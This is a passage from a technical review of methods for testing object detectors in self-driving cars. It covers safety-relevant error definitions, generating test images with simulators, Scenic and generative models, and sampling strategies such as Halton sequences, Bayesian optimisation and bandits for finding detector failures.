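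A limitation is the assumption that the chance of a perception error depends only on the current state. Many systems combine several frames to track an object, which breaks this assumption. Errors also tend to come in runs, because consecutive frames look alike. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the object in ten particular frames in a row is one in ten billion. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 4%. A risk function that assumes independent misses would greatly underestimate the danger of long runs of them.

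The choice of cost can also change which errors matter. In the earlier example that starts at 17 m/s and 40 m, if a camera that takes 30 pictures a second misses only the first frame, the impact speed rises from 6.1 to 6.4 m/s. The missed frame adds no risk if every collision has a cost of 1, which agrees with the region of uncertainty, but it adds risk if the cost is the impact speed.

### Requirements for the detector as a whole

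An engineer who is choosing a detector may want to know how good it has to be before looking at individual errors. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, derive this from a simulation of the whole vehicle. They describe a detector by a short list of performance figures η, such as its detection probability and field of view. The acceptable detectors are those in the set

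I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ}

where P_fail(η) is the probability that a run with such a detector ends in failure and γ is the limit that the engineer chooses. The method needs a simulator of the closed loop but no pictures and no finished detector.

For the simple braking car, a formula gives a rough answer. At 40 mph, the car needs 49 m to stop, including the half-second delay. A camera that reports every obstacle continuously once it is within 49 m is therefore good enough at any speed up to 40 mph, provided the obstacle does not first appear closer than the stopping distance.

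Collision avoidance between aircraft has no such simple formula. Katz and colleagues used three parameters. Two describe how the detection probability falls with distance, and the third is the camera's horizontal field of view. They set γ at 0.3, which allowed up to 30% of the simulated encounters to end in a near mid-air collision. This limit suits a test of the method, since the encounters would otherwise end in such a collision, but it is not a standard for real aircraft. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of the 3,528 parameter combinations on their grid.

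Their faster method, called smoothing bandits, runs one simulation at a time. It favours combinations that look safe or that it has rarely tried, and it counts each result partly towards similar combinations. On the pendulum, it found most of the acceptable set after 500 runs, while the full grid required 4.41 million. After 2,000 runs, it had also accepted two combinations that were not safe enough.

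A derived requirement doesn't classify individual errors. Suppose two detectors each report 95% of cars at every distance, but one misses random frames and the other never detects grey vans. They have the same performance figures, so both pass or both fail. Yet the second will produce collisions from the region of uncertainty whenever the obstacle is a grey van, while the first rarely will. Engineers could add a figure for how long gaps last, but each extra figure makes the set harder to compute.

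### Weighting objects by danger

The definitions so far all need a model of the controller. Safety-weighted metrics use less information and score a detector on recorded scenes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) defines a score from 0 to 1 based on how well the detector finds and tracks objects, how dangerous the missed objects are and how long detection takes. The paper appeared online in December 2025, but the metric probably dates from about 2020, because the paper's references stop in that year and include a web page accessed that June.

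To find the dangerous objects, the metric predicts where everything will be over slightly more than the time the car needs to brake to a stop. An object is critical if the detector misses it and it comes closer than a safe distance, which the researchers take from a published set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The metric then estimates the impact speed and multiplies the frame's score by a factor:

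| Likely result of a collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

If a detector misses several critical objects, only the lowest factor counts. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported nothing that was not there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist in the car's path, and the score was 0. (Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in this scene to make a collision possible.)

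The score can reverse the usual ranking of detectors. In a simulated motorway scene, YOLOv3 found 23% of the objects and scored 0.14, while RRC found only 4% but scored 0.19 because more of the objects it found were relevant to a collision. Both scores are very low, and they depend on factors the researchers chose.

The metric depends on the objects' positions and speeds and on the car's speed and braking ability, but not on what the controller does. Suppose the simple car approaches a stopped car at 10 m/s and the camera misses the stopped car at 15 m. The metric can count this as a serious error, but in the closed loop it is harmless if the radar has already made the car brake. Any start at this speed from beyond 30 m lies outside the region of uncertainty.

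A safe zone is a simpler way to select objects. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) calculate this zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. A monitor in the moving car ignores objects outside the zone and compares several detectors' results for objects inside it. It raises an alarm if the results differ too much in an object's class, distance or size.

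The researchers tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, using a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera's network detected a truck, and the lidar's network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor stopped the car. The researchers describe the test as qualitative, so it gives no error rates. Comparing detectors also can't reveal an object that all of them miss.

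### Inserting errors without a detector

Fault injection deliberately gives the controller wrong information and measures what happens. The pessimistic model is an extreme case of this. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) inserts six milder kinds of error between perception and control. The experiments need a simulated vehicle with its controller, but no images or neural network.

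In the simulation, a car has to cross a street through a gap between five other cars that have the right of way. The simulation ran 8,695 times without added errors and 9,661 times with them. All runs included ordinary sensor noise, and about 1% of those without added errors ended in a collision. The table shows how much each kind of error multiplied the odds of a collision.

| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
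|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 times |
| Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times |
| A car that does not exist appears | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

The result for nonexistent cars is important because other methods often leave out such errors. Corso and colleagues assume that false alarms do not affect the risk of a collision between aircraft. At this crossing, false alarms more than doubled the odds of a collision. A likely reason is that the controller times its crossing to fit a gap in the traffic, so a nonexistent car can cause it to cross in a worse gap.

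The order of the errors in the table depends partly on how large Nascimento and colleagues made them. They blocked 40° to 60° of the view and delayed information by at most 0.58 seconds, and a longer delay might have ranked higher. They also used one crossing and a deliberately simple controller. Their figures show how these errors affect this car, but not how often a real detector would make them.

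### One scene under each definition

Suppose the simple braking car travels at 15 m/s and needs 35.6 m to stop. In the first case, a parked car blocks its lane 50 m ahead. In the second, a pedestrian has just stepped into the lane 15 m ahead. In the third, the only object is an oncoming car that stays in the next lane. Assume the radar detects vehicles but not pedestrians, and the safe zone reaches as far as the stopping distance. The table shows how each definition applies when the camera misses the object.

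| Definition | Parked car | Pedestrian | Oncoming car | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of uncertainty | Inside | Outside, since the car crashes either way | Outside, since the car is safe either way | Yes or no |
| Backward reachable tube | Inside only if the actual camera reports it too late | Inside | Outside | Yes or no |
| Risk weight, with impact speed as the cost | Close to zero if later frames are usually right | Above zero | Zero | Degree |
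| Derived requirement | Camera must report it by 35.6 m | No camera is good enough | None | Yes or no for the whole detector |
| Safety-weighted metric | Critical | Critical, with the heaviest penalty | Depends on the gap between the lanes | Degree |
| Safe zone | Outside until it is 35.6 m away | Inside | Outside unless the car steers towards it | Yes or no |
| Fault injection, with the object always missing | More collisions | Same number of collisions | Same number of collisions | Degree |

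The region of uncertainty and the risk weight rank the first two errors in opposite order. If the camera misses the parked car in only one frame, the braking car still stops with almost 14 m to spare. If it misses the pedestrian in only one frame, the impact speed rises from 12.8 to 13.0 m/s. An engineer who used only the region of uncertainty to choose test images would not test the detector on this pedestrian, even though earlier braking would make the crash less severe.

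For this car, the region and the safe zone don't overlap, because the region contains only obstacles beyond the stopping distance and the safe zone contains only objects within it. The safe zone is a poor guide for choosing test images because a car that has not started braking when an obstacle enters the zone can no longer avoid a crash. It is better suited to its original purpose of limiting which disagreements between detectors can stop a moving car.

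The oncoming car can matter if the detector reports it in the wrong lane and this triggers emergency braking. An engineer can add a penalty for needless braking to a risk function and weigh it against the penalty for a crash.

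## Turning road situations into test images

The region of uncertainty is a set of speeds and distances, but the network takes images as input. To test the network in this region, engineers need a program that turns a description such as "a stationary car 40 m ahead" into an image. They also have to decide what else in the image may vary.

### Modification space and generation function

A modification space is a space of a few meaningful scene parameters, such as a car's position and the brightness of the picture. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, define a generation function that maps each point of this space to one image:

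γ: M → X̃

M is the modification space, and X̃ is the small set of pictures that its parameters can produce. The 2017 braking paper uses the same construction but calls M the abstract space and γ the concretization function.

These changes differ from adversarial perturbations, in which a program alters individual pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gives a wrong answer. A particular pattern of tiny pixel changes is unlikely to arise by chance on a road, but a car can appear in the middle of the road on a dull day without any attacker being involved. An engineer can also act on a failure to detect that car, for example by collecting more training pictures of cars in that position.

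### The three-dimensional example

Dreossi and colleagues start from pictures of a single car on a two-lane desert highway. They vary the car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The modification space is therefore a cube, and three numbers describe a picture made up of 1,800,000 values. The point (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture with the car close by on the left. The point (1, 0, 0) moves the car to the right, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright picture with the car far away on the right.

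The researchers defined the link between the distance coordinate and metres by hand. Their published examples all fit one scale:

distance coordinate = distance in metres / 200

A car 40 m away has the coordinate 0.2, one 56 m away has 0.28, and the picture at 4.88 m that Inception-v3 got wrong has 0.0244. These coordinates imply that the far face of the cube is at 200 m, although the simulated car never starts more than 60 m from the obstacle.

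The controller uses the network only beyond 30 m, so the relevant pictures have distance coordinates from 0.15 to 0.30, which is 15% of the cube. The researchers tested AlexNet and Inception-v3 on 1,000 points spread evenly over the whole cube, so only about 150 of them could have been in this range. Starting at 25 mph and 40 m fixes the distance coordinate at 0.2 and leaves a square of lateral positions and brightness levels. The researchers chose the point (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) from this square, a fairly dark picture with the car in the middle of the road.

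Speed has no coordinate, because a still picture of a car 40 m away looks the same at any speed. For the simple braking car of the earlier sections, one such picture represents every speed in the region at that distance, from 13.6 to 16 m/s. The network needs to process the picture only once, but the program must add the speed again when it simulates the run.

This simplification also leaves out the effects of speed on a real image, such as motion blur or camera tilt under hard braking. A detector that compares successive frames would need to be tested on short videos, and speed would then need its own coordinate.

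### Pasting cars onto roads

The simplest generators paste a picture of a car onto a picture of an empty road. As the distance coordinate approaches 1, the 2017 testing tool shrinks the car and moves it towards the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road appear to meet on the horizon. The tool came with about a dozen road backgrounds and car models.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, built a larger generator with 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. For each road, the user draws a trapezoid in which cars may stand. The user then sets the size of a car at the trapezoid's near and far edges, and the tool calculates the sizes in between.

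The modification space has 14 dimensions. Four are choices from a list, covering the background and up to three car models. Six give the positions of the cars, and the last four are brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. With three cars, the choices of background and models alone give about 1.6 million combinations.

The researchers measure how different two pictures are by counting 1 for each change of background or car model and adding the Euclidean distance between the other ten values. In their example, two pictures that differ only in a car's position are 0.48 apart, while changing the background and one car model gives a distance of 2. Other weights are possible. With these, replacing one white hatchback with another counts as much as moving a car across the full width of the permitted area.

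With pasted pictures, it is easy to get the distance scale wrong. On a flat road, the gap in the picture between the horizon and a car's wheels is inversely proportional to the car's distance. Suppose a tool moves the car in equal steps from a near edge, at distance d₀, towards the vanishing point. The coordinate z then corresponds to a distance of

d = d₀ / (1 − z)

If the near edge is 5 m away, a coordinate of 0.2 makes the car appear about 6 m away, not 40 m. The table compares the two scales and gives the width of a 1.8 m wide car in an image 1,000 pixels across, assuming a camera with a 60° field of view.

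| Distance | Coordinate if even in metres (up to 200 m) | Coordinate if even in the picture (from 5 m) | Width of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.025 | 0 | 312 pixels |
| 30 m | 0.15 | 0.83 | 52 pixels |
| 40 m | 0.20 | 0.88 | 39 pixels |
| 60 m | 0.30 | 0.92 | 26 pixels |
| 200 m | 1.00 | 0.98 | 8 pixels |

An engineer who confused the two scales would test the network on a large, close car but enter the result in the simulation as if the car were small and distant. This would probably overstate the network's performance.

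### Simulators and scene programs

Driving simulators and game engines avoid this problem because they build a three-dimensional scene and calculate what a camera would see, so an object's distance in the picture matches its distance in the scene. They can also add shadows and let one object hide another. The cow experiment used the Unity game engine and varied the cow's lateral position (by up to 4 m either way), its rotation and the amount of red in the picture.

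The game Grand Theft Auto V allows a wider choice. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) lists parameters that include the time of day, the car's model, colour and heading, and its position on any road on the game's map.

Setting so many parameters independently would produce many useless scenes, such as cars that overlap or face a wall. *Scenic* (2018) introduced a programming language, also called Scenic, that lets an engineer describe which scenes are allowed and how likely each one is. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic and produce as many examples as needed. The journal version, *Scenic* (2020), extended the language to describe how cars and pedestrians behave over time.

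In Scenic, the slice of the cube that matters for the braking car takes about one line:

`new Car at ego offset by Range(-2, 2) @ Range(30, 60)`

"Ego" is the car with the camera. The line places another car 30 to 60 m ahead of it and up to 2 m to its left or right. A "require" statement can rule out unwanted scenes. In the Grand Theft Auto study, one such statement rejects any scene in which part of the other car is outside the camera's view.

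Scenic can also set details at random when the script leaves them out, such as a car's model or colour, as *David vs. Goliath* (2025) explains in a comparison of language models that write Scenic code. The same line can produce a red van in one run and a grey saloon in the next. To get one image for each point, as the definition of γ requires, an engineer has to record these random choices too. Otherwise, nobody can reproduce a failure or tell whether the distance or the colour caused it.

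### Scenario programs written by language models

Writing Scenic programs takes practice, and recent research uses large language models for much of the work. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) summarised Californian collision reports in a paragraph each and gave the summaries to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a few worked examples. The model wrote a program in about 30 seconds, and a person usually had to make only minor corrections. Their benchmark contains 27 near-accident scenarios based on such reports. It tests how a car drives rather than how well it detects objects, but an engineer could run a detector on the same scenes.

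In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) use GPT-4o mini to read the text and sketch of a US crash report and fill in a form with fields for the weather, road, vehicles and traffic rules. A fixed template, rather than the model, then converts the form into Scenic code for the CARLA simulator. Across 50 cases, the forms matched ones written by people on 99% of the content. The model made no errors on weather and roads and a few on the vehicles' movements, partly because arrows in police sketches can be ambiguous.

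When a crash report leaves something out, the converter inserts a default, such as a speed of 10 m/s. The resulting scene always runs, but some of its details come from the software rather than the crash. Crash reports also don't contain the region of uncertainty, so to use such a program for the braking car, an engineer would still have to set the program's speeds and distances to match that region.

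### Pictures from generative models

Generative models can produce more realistic images than most simulators. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) combines the two. The simulator AirSim produces a map that assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, car or building. A neural network trained on photographs of European cities then turns the map into a realistic street scene. The researchers vary the scene through meaningful simulator parameters, the position and orientation of the car that carries the camera.

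*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) produces test images for an object detector with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, retrained on real road scenes. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, none of which represents distance or brightness. An engineer who wants a car exactly 40 m away therefore needs another way to control the image.

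Diffusion models also generate other parts of a test. Most of the examples in the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) produce road layouts, starting positions or vehicle paths, which a simulator can then turn into images. Neural rendering instead reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions, so engineers can move the camera or the other cars and render new views.

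### Automatic labels and where they fail

A person has to draw a box around each car in a photograph from a real road. A generator that places the cars in the picture has their positions and sizes, so it can calculate the correct boxes. This makes it practical to test a detector on thousands of pictures without anyone looking at them.

The label describes what is in the scene, which may differ from what is visible in the picture. If a truck hides almost all of a car, the label still includes the car, and the program counts a missed detection that no detector could have avoided. The 2018 generator checks that each car is visible. Stricter rules also remove useful tests. For example, the "require" statement in the Grand Theft Auto study excludes a car whose front half is just entering the picture from a side street, even though a braking system should detect such a car as early as possible.

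A distant car causes a similar problem. AlexNet's input is 227 by 227 pixels. If a program shrinks the whole picture from the table to that width, a car 60 m away is only about 6 pixels wide. The label is still correct, and the braking system still needs to detect the car. But if the detector misses it, the cause may be the resolution, in which case a longer lens might help but more training would not.

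The right answer may be unclear in an implausible scene. A pasted car can float above the road or stand half inside a wall, and few people would count missing it as an error. Other scenes are unusual but possible. The 2017 braking paper gives the picture's coordinates for three collisions, and in all three the stationary car is in the middle of the two-lane road rather than in either lane. A broken-down car could end up there, so an engineer has to decide whether the braking system must handle it.

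Generative models add the risk that the picture does not match its label. Attaoui and colleagues assume that the realistic street scene keeps the objects from the simulator's map, but they warn that the generator can produce, for example, a bush where the map has a car. A detector that correctly reports no car then appears to have failed. They therefore added a score to their search to separate relevant pictures from irrelevant ones.

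### What the space leaves out

No search can find a failure that depends on something outside the modification space. The desert cube has a coordinate for brightness but none for the angle of the sun. Raising the brightness lightens the whole picture, but it does not add a low sun behind the obstacle, glare in the lens or long shadows across the road. If a network misses cars only against a low sun, testing every point in the cube would not reveal it. Nor would it reveal failures that appear only when something the cube holds fixed is changed, such as the desert background or the height of the camera.

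In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) simulated a car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car behind them. The broken-down car's colour was one of the parameters the search could change. When the broken-down car was orange, the network did not detect the cones, and the simulated car changed lanes too late and crashed. The researchers would have missed this failure if they had kept the broken-down car white.

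Engineers cannot include every parameter of a road situation in the tests. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 possible images and 14 give 100 trillion, so a given number of tests covers a smaller share of the combinations with each parameter added.

Crash reports can suggest parameters that engineers have not thought of, but only if the software can represent them. In the pipeline of Safa and colleagues, the form describes the time as "daytime" or "nighttime", which the template converts to 12:00 and 22:00. CARLA can render a sunset, but none of the 2,000 variations the researchers generated of each scenario includes one, because the template uses only these two times. If a crash report listed a low sun as the cause, the form would probably be filled in with "sunny" and "daytime", and the test would take place at noon.

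## Searching the image space for detector failures

A generator can produce far more pictures than anyone can test, so engineers need a rule for choosing which ones to try. They can spread a limited number of tests evenly over the modification space, so that no large part of it stays untested, or concentrate them where failures seem likely, to find more failures in the same computing time. VerifAI, the toolkit Dreossi and colleagues used to find the orange car that hid the traffic cones, offers both options. Its active samplers use earlier results to choose the next test, and its passive samplers do not.

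### Halton and lattice sequences

Random sampling leaves gaps. Suppose a detector fails in a cube whose sides are a tenth as long as those of a three-dimensional modification space. The cube fills a thousandth of the space, so 1,000 random tests hit it once on average but have a 37% chance of all missing it. Low-discrepancy sequences space points more evenly, which makes such gaps less likely.

The Halton sequence uses a different prime number as the base for each dimension. Each coordinate of point number i is i written in that dimension's base, with the digits reversed and placed after "0.". The number 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3 it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. The table gives the first six points in bases 2 and 3. The last column gives the second coordinate scaled to the range of 30 to 60 m that matters for the braking car.

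| Point | In base 2 | First coordinate | In base 3 | Second coordinate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 40.0 m |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 | 50.0 m |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 | 33.3 m |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 | 43.3 m |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 | 53.3 m |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 | 36.7 m |

Later points keep filling the gaps between earlier ones, so an engineer can stop at any time or carry on without starting again.

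For a lattice sequence, the engineer fixes the number of points m in advance and picks an irrational number α for every dimension after the first. Point i is then

(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂}, …)

where the curly brackets mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". With m = 6 and α₁ = √2, the points are (0.17, 0.41), (0.33, 0.83), (0.50, 0.24), (0.67, 0.66), (0.83, 0.07) and (1.00, 0.49). Stopping early is a mistake here, because the first coordinate rises steadily. After half the tests, the upper half of that dimension is still untouched.

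Halton points are also spread less evenly as the number of dimensions grows. A space with 14 dimensions requires the first 14 primes, the last two of which are 41 and 43. In those two dimensions, the first 40 points have coordinates i/41 and i/43, so they all lie on one line. If the two parameters were contrast and colour, none of the 40 pictures would combine low contrast with strong colour.

### What even sampling found in 2017

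In the 2017 braking study, Dreossi and colleagues ran the classifiers AlexNet and Inception-v3 on pictures from 1,000 lattice points in the desert cube. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures. AlexNet tended to do well when the car was in one of the two lanes and worse when it was in the middle of the road, and the researchers suspect that its training included too few pictures of cars there. With the lattice method, they also found an isolated failure of Inception-v3 at the point (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), surrounded by pictures that it classified correctly. The picture at this point shows the car at 4.88 m, a distance at which the controller does not use the camera.

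For the cow-detection network, the researchers compared a Halton sequence with a regular grid. Both found the same cluster of failures, but only one also found an isolated failure. Sampling the space evenly is a fairly dependable way to find large clusters, but finding a small one depends partly on chance.

The 2017 testing tool did the same for two object detectors, SqueezeDet, which was designed for driving, and YOLO, a general-purpose detector. Dreossi and colleagues made 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a countryside road, with the car's positions taken from a Halton sequence, and recorded each detector's confidence and intersection over union. SqueezeDet generally scored high on both measures but had a blind area for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO's scores fell with distance, and it had a blind area on the far left. An average over all 1,000 pictures would not have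 revealed either blind area. The researchers note that a full comparison would need other cars and backgrounds, since a blind area could be specific to this combination of road and car.

All four networks date from 2012 to 2016, so their blind areas say nothing about the detectors in current cars.

### The surrogate loop

A thousand tests leave most of the space untested. To estimate what happens between the tested points, Dreossi and colleagues fit a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the network's answer directly from the scene parameters. Their loop has four steps:

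1. Sample. Choose some points, generate their pictures and record the network's answers.
2. Interpolate. Fit a function that passes through the recorded answers and fills in the values between them.
3. Test. Choose fresh points and count how often the surrogate and the network disagree.
4. Repeat. If they disagree too often, add more points and fit the function again.

After 1,000 lattice points, the researchers compared each surrogate with its network on 300 random pictures. The surrogate disagreed with AlexNet on 26 pictures (an error rate of 0.0867) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (0.1733). These rates measure how well each surrogate imitates its network, not how often the network is wrong. Inception-v3 was harder to predict, though it was the better classifier.

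The loop is not guaranteed to end, because the surrogate may never reach the required accuracy if the network's output changes abruptly between neighbouring points. Dreossi and colleagues report that the surrogate always reached it in practice.

A low error rate can also be misleading when failures are rare. If a network fails on 5% of pictures, a surrogate that always predicts "correct" has an error rate of 5%, so a loop with a limit of 10% would accept it even though it predicts no failures. Engineers using a surrogate to find failures should therefore check how many of the known failures it predicts. The AlexNet surrogate passed a practical test of this kind. It predicted failures for fairly dark pictures with the car near the middle of the road, and the researchers chose from this region the picture that led to a collision from a starting speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 m.

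Recent research uses learned surrogates to avoid running slow simulations. *DreamTest* (2026) applies them to agents that learn by trial and error, such as one that parks a car. Each method proposed 50 test configurations, and the researchers counted how many new failures the simulator confirmed. In the parking task, *DreamTest* with a single surrogate found an average of 10.2 new failures, compared with 5.4 for the best competing surrogate. Methods without a surrogate did considerably worse. On a small simulated racing car, searches that started from known failures used many of their tests to repeat those failures.

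### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that gives both a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty for every untested point. The 2017 testing tool models the detector's score as a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at different points as correlated random values. The closer two points are, the more alike their scores should be. After some tests, the prediction for a new point u is

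μ(u) = k(u) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(u) = k(u, u) − k(u) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(u)ᵀ

Here y lists the scores so far, K holds the covariances between the tested points, k(u) holds those between u and the tested points, σ² is the noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix. The first line gives the predicted score and the second its variance. The next test is the point with the smallest lower confidence bound:

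μ(u) − √β × s(u)

A low score means the detector is close to failing, so the first term favours points where failure looks likely. The second term favours points about which little is known, and the constant β sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a detector usually scores 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between scores at two distances d metres apart is exp(−d²/200). In the only test so far, at 40 m, the detector scored 0.5. The next test could be at 42 m or 60 m.

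| Candidate | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty s | Bound with √β = 2 | Bound with √β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

With √β = 2, the program tests the car at 60 m, although the predicted score is higher there. With √β = 0.5, it tests close to 40 m, where the score was low.

The formula for μ assumes an average score of zero, so in this example the program first subtracts 0.7 from every score and adds it back at the end. Without this step, every unexplored part of the space would look like a failure.

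Bayesian optimisation searches for the single lowest score and needs few tests to find it, so it is useful when each test is a long simulation. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies it to a complete driving function for this reason. Bayesian optimisation is less suitable for mapping all the regions of the image space where a detector fails. Dreossi and colleagues used the Halton sequence instead in their comparison of SqueezeDet and YOLO.

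### Cross-entropy search and bandits

The cross-entropy method starts with a probability distribution over the scene parameters, draws tests from it, and shifts the distribution towards the tests that produced failures. VerifAI divides the range of each parameter into equal buckets. Suppose the buckets for distance are 30–40 m, 40–50 m and 50–60 m, and each starts with a probability of one third. If the first round produces one failure in the nearest bucket, two in the middle one and seven in the farthest, the simplest version of the method changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. After a few rounds, nearly all the tests are in the farthest bucket, and the search may miss a second kind of failure at 35 m.

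Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, address this by treating the buckets like slot machines with unknown payouts. Each bucket j gets the value

Q = μ̂ + √((2/T) ln t)

where μ̂ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, T is the number of tests in the bucket, and t is the number of tests overall. The program chooses the bucket with the highest value. After 100 tests, a bucket with 20 failures in 50 tests has a value of 0.83, and one with a single failure in 5 tests has a value of 1.56. The program picks the second because five tests are too few to dismiss it.

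Both samplers handle each parameter separately, so they can miss patterns that involve a combination of parameters. If a detector fails on near cars in dark pictures and on far cars in bright ones, the failures divide equally between near and far and between dark and bright. No bucket then has more failures than another, so the results don't help guide the search.

Viswanadha and colleagues also extended the search to several requirements at once. A rulebook ranks the requirements, for example by placing "no collision" above "obey traffic law", and may leave some pairs unranked. The program keeps the worst runs found so far, discarding a run when it finds a worse one and keeping both when the rulebook doesn't determine which is worse. It runs more tests from the buckets that led to the remaining runs.

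They tried this at a simulated crossroads where a car had to stay at least 5 m from each of five others. With the five requirements ranked, the search found situations that violated four of them at once, or all five when it ran five simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found situations that violated three, or four in parallel. The cross-entropy sampler found nothing when the researchers merged the five requirements into one that failed only if all five did. A run that violated four requirements then counted the same as one that violated none, so partial failures could not guide the search.

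In seven other driving scenarios, each with 30 minutes of computing time, the five parallel processes completed 2.7 to 5 times as many simulations as a single process. The bandit sampler found more failures than the Halton sequence, and slightly fewer but more varied failures than cross-entropy. These scenarios test driving behaviour, but the same samplers can choose the brightness of an image or the position of a car in it.

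### Searching for failures that differ from one another

The search can also aim explicitly for variety. Attaoui and colleagues, whose generator turns simulator maps into realistic street scenes, use a genetic algorithm that scores each picture on how well the network outlines the cars, measured as intersection over union, and on how closely the picture resembles earlier ones. Over 100 generations, the algorithm combines and slightly changes the settings of the most promising pictures. It adds a new picture to an archive only if the picture differs enough from those already there, or if the network does worse on it than on its nearest neighbour, which the new picture then replaces.

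The network in their street-scene experiment assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The table gives median results over ten runs. A lower intersection over union means the search found harder pictures, and a greater distance between pictures means more variety.

| Method | Intersection over union | Distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Search for low accuracy only | 0.67 | 12.8 |
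| Search for low accuracy and variety | 0.77 | 15.0 |
| Same search on plain simulator images | 0.84 | 12.9 |
| Random settings | 0.85 | 11.0 |

The first two rows show that the search found less severe failures when it also had to find different ones. In both searches, the network identified no car pixels correctly in at least a quarter of the pictures. The comparison with random settings slightly favors the search for variety, because its results include only pictures kept in the archive, while the random results include nearly all the pictures generated.

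*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* notes that an object detector can produce thousands of detections for one picture, while the search needs a single number to minimise. The detections must therefore be reduced to one number, and the choice of number determines which failures the search finds. For example, minimising the confidence for one particular car finds missed detections, but not false alarms elsewhere in the picture.

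*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint parts of real photographs of cars to try to make a detector fail. Some, but not all, of the resulting images caused a detection failure. The share that did is the success rate of this one search, not an error rate on the road, because a better search would raise it without any change in the detector.

### Error tables

A list of a thousand failures is of little use until someone finds what they have in common. An error table has one row for each failure and one column for each feature of the scene. Some features are parameters that the sampler sets, such as brightness. Others describe the finished image, such as the colour of the car or whether the road runs through a forest.

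In the 2018 retraining study, Dreossi and colleagues analysed 500 failures of SqueezeDet in this way. For features without a natural order, they counted how often each combination occurred. A forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it appeared 13 times. They concluded that the detector did not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. This is weak evidence, because 13 is under 3% of the failures and the table contains no successes to compare them with. If colour makes no difference and 40% of all test pictures show a white car, about 40% of the failures will show one too.

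For features with ordered values, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. The lateral position of the first car had the largest weight (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). The paper first explains that a large weight marks a feature that hardly matters, because failures occur across its whole range, but then concludes from these results that the detector is sensitive to all three features. Varying one feature at a time in a few failed pictures would show which interpretation is right.

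The table can still guide the search. The researchers restricted the sampler to the car models, backgrounds and settings that recurred among the failures, and tested 10,000 pictures with each method:

| Sampler | Failures in 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| Guided by the error table | 329 |
| Halton | 287 |
| Uniform random | 103 |
| Random with a minimum distance between failures | 96 |

The gap between Halton and random sampling is odd, because both should find failures roughly in proportion to the share of the space that failures occupy, and the random count should vary by only about 10 either way. Halton points are spread unevenly in many dimensions, which may partly explain the gap. The study's timings show a gap in the opposite direction, with an average of 92 seconds to find a failure with Halton and 30 seconds with random sampling.

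Captions are a newer alternative to tables. *AUTHENTICATION* uses a model that describes images in words to suggest why the detector failed on each image. The model also tended to report detection failures in unaltered photographs, and often in generated images that had caused none. Its explanations therefore need to be compared with cases where the detector succeeded, as error tables do.

### Retraining on the failures

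Counterexample-guided data augmentation adds the failures to the training images and retrains the detector. The "counterexamples" are detector errors, and nobody has checked whether they cause a collision. Dreossi and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated images. On 750 others, 98.5% of the cars it reported were in the images (precision), and it reported 98.4% of the cars present (recall).

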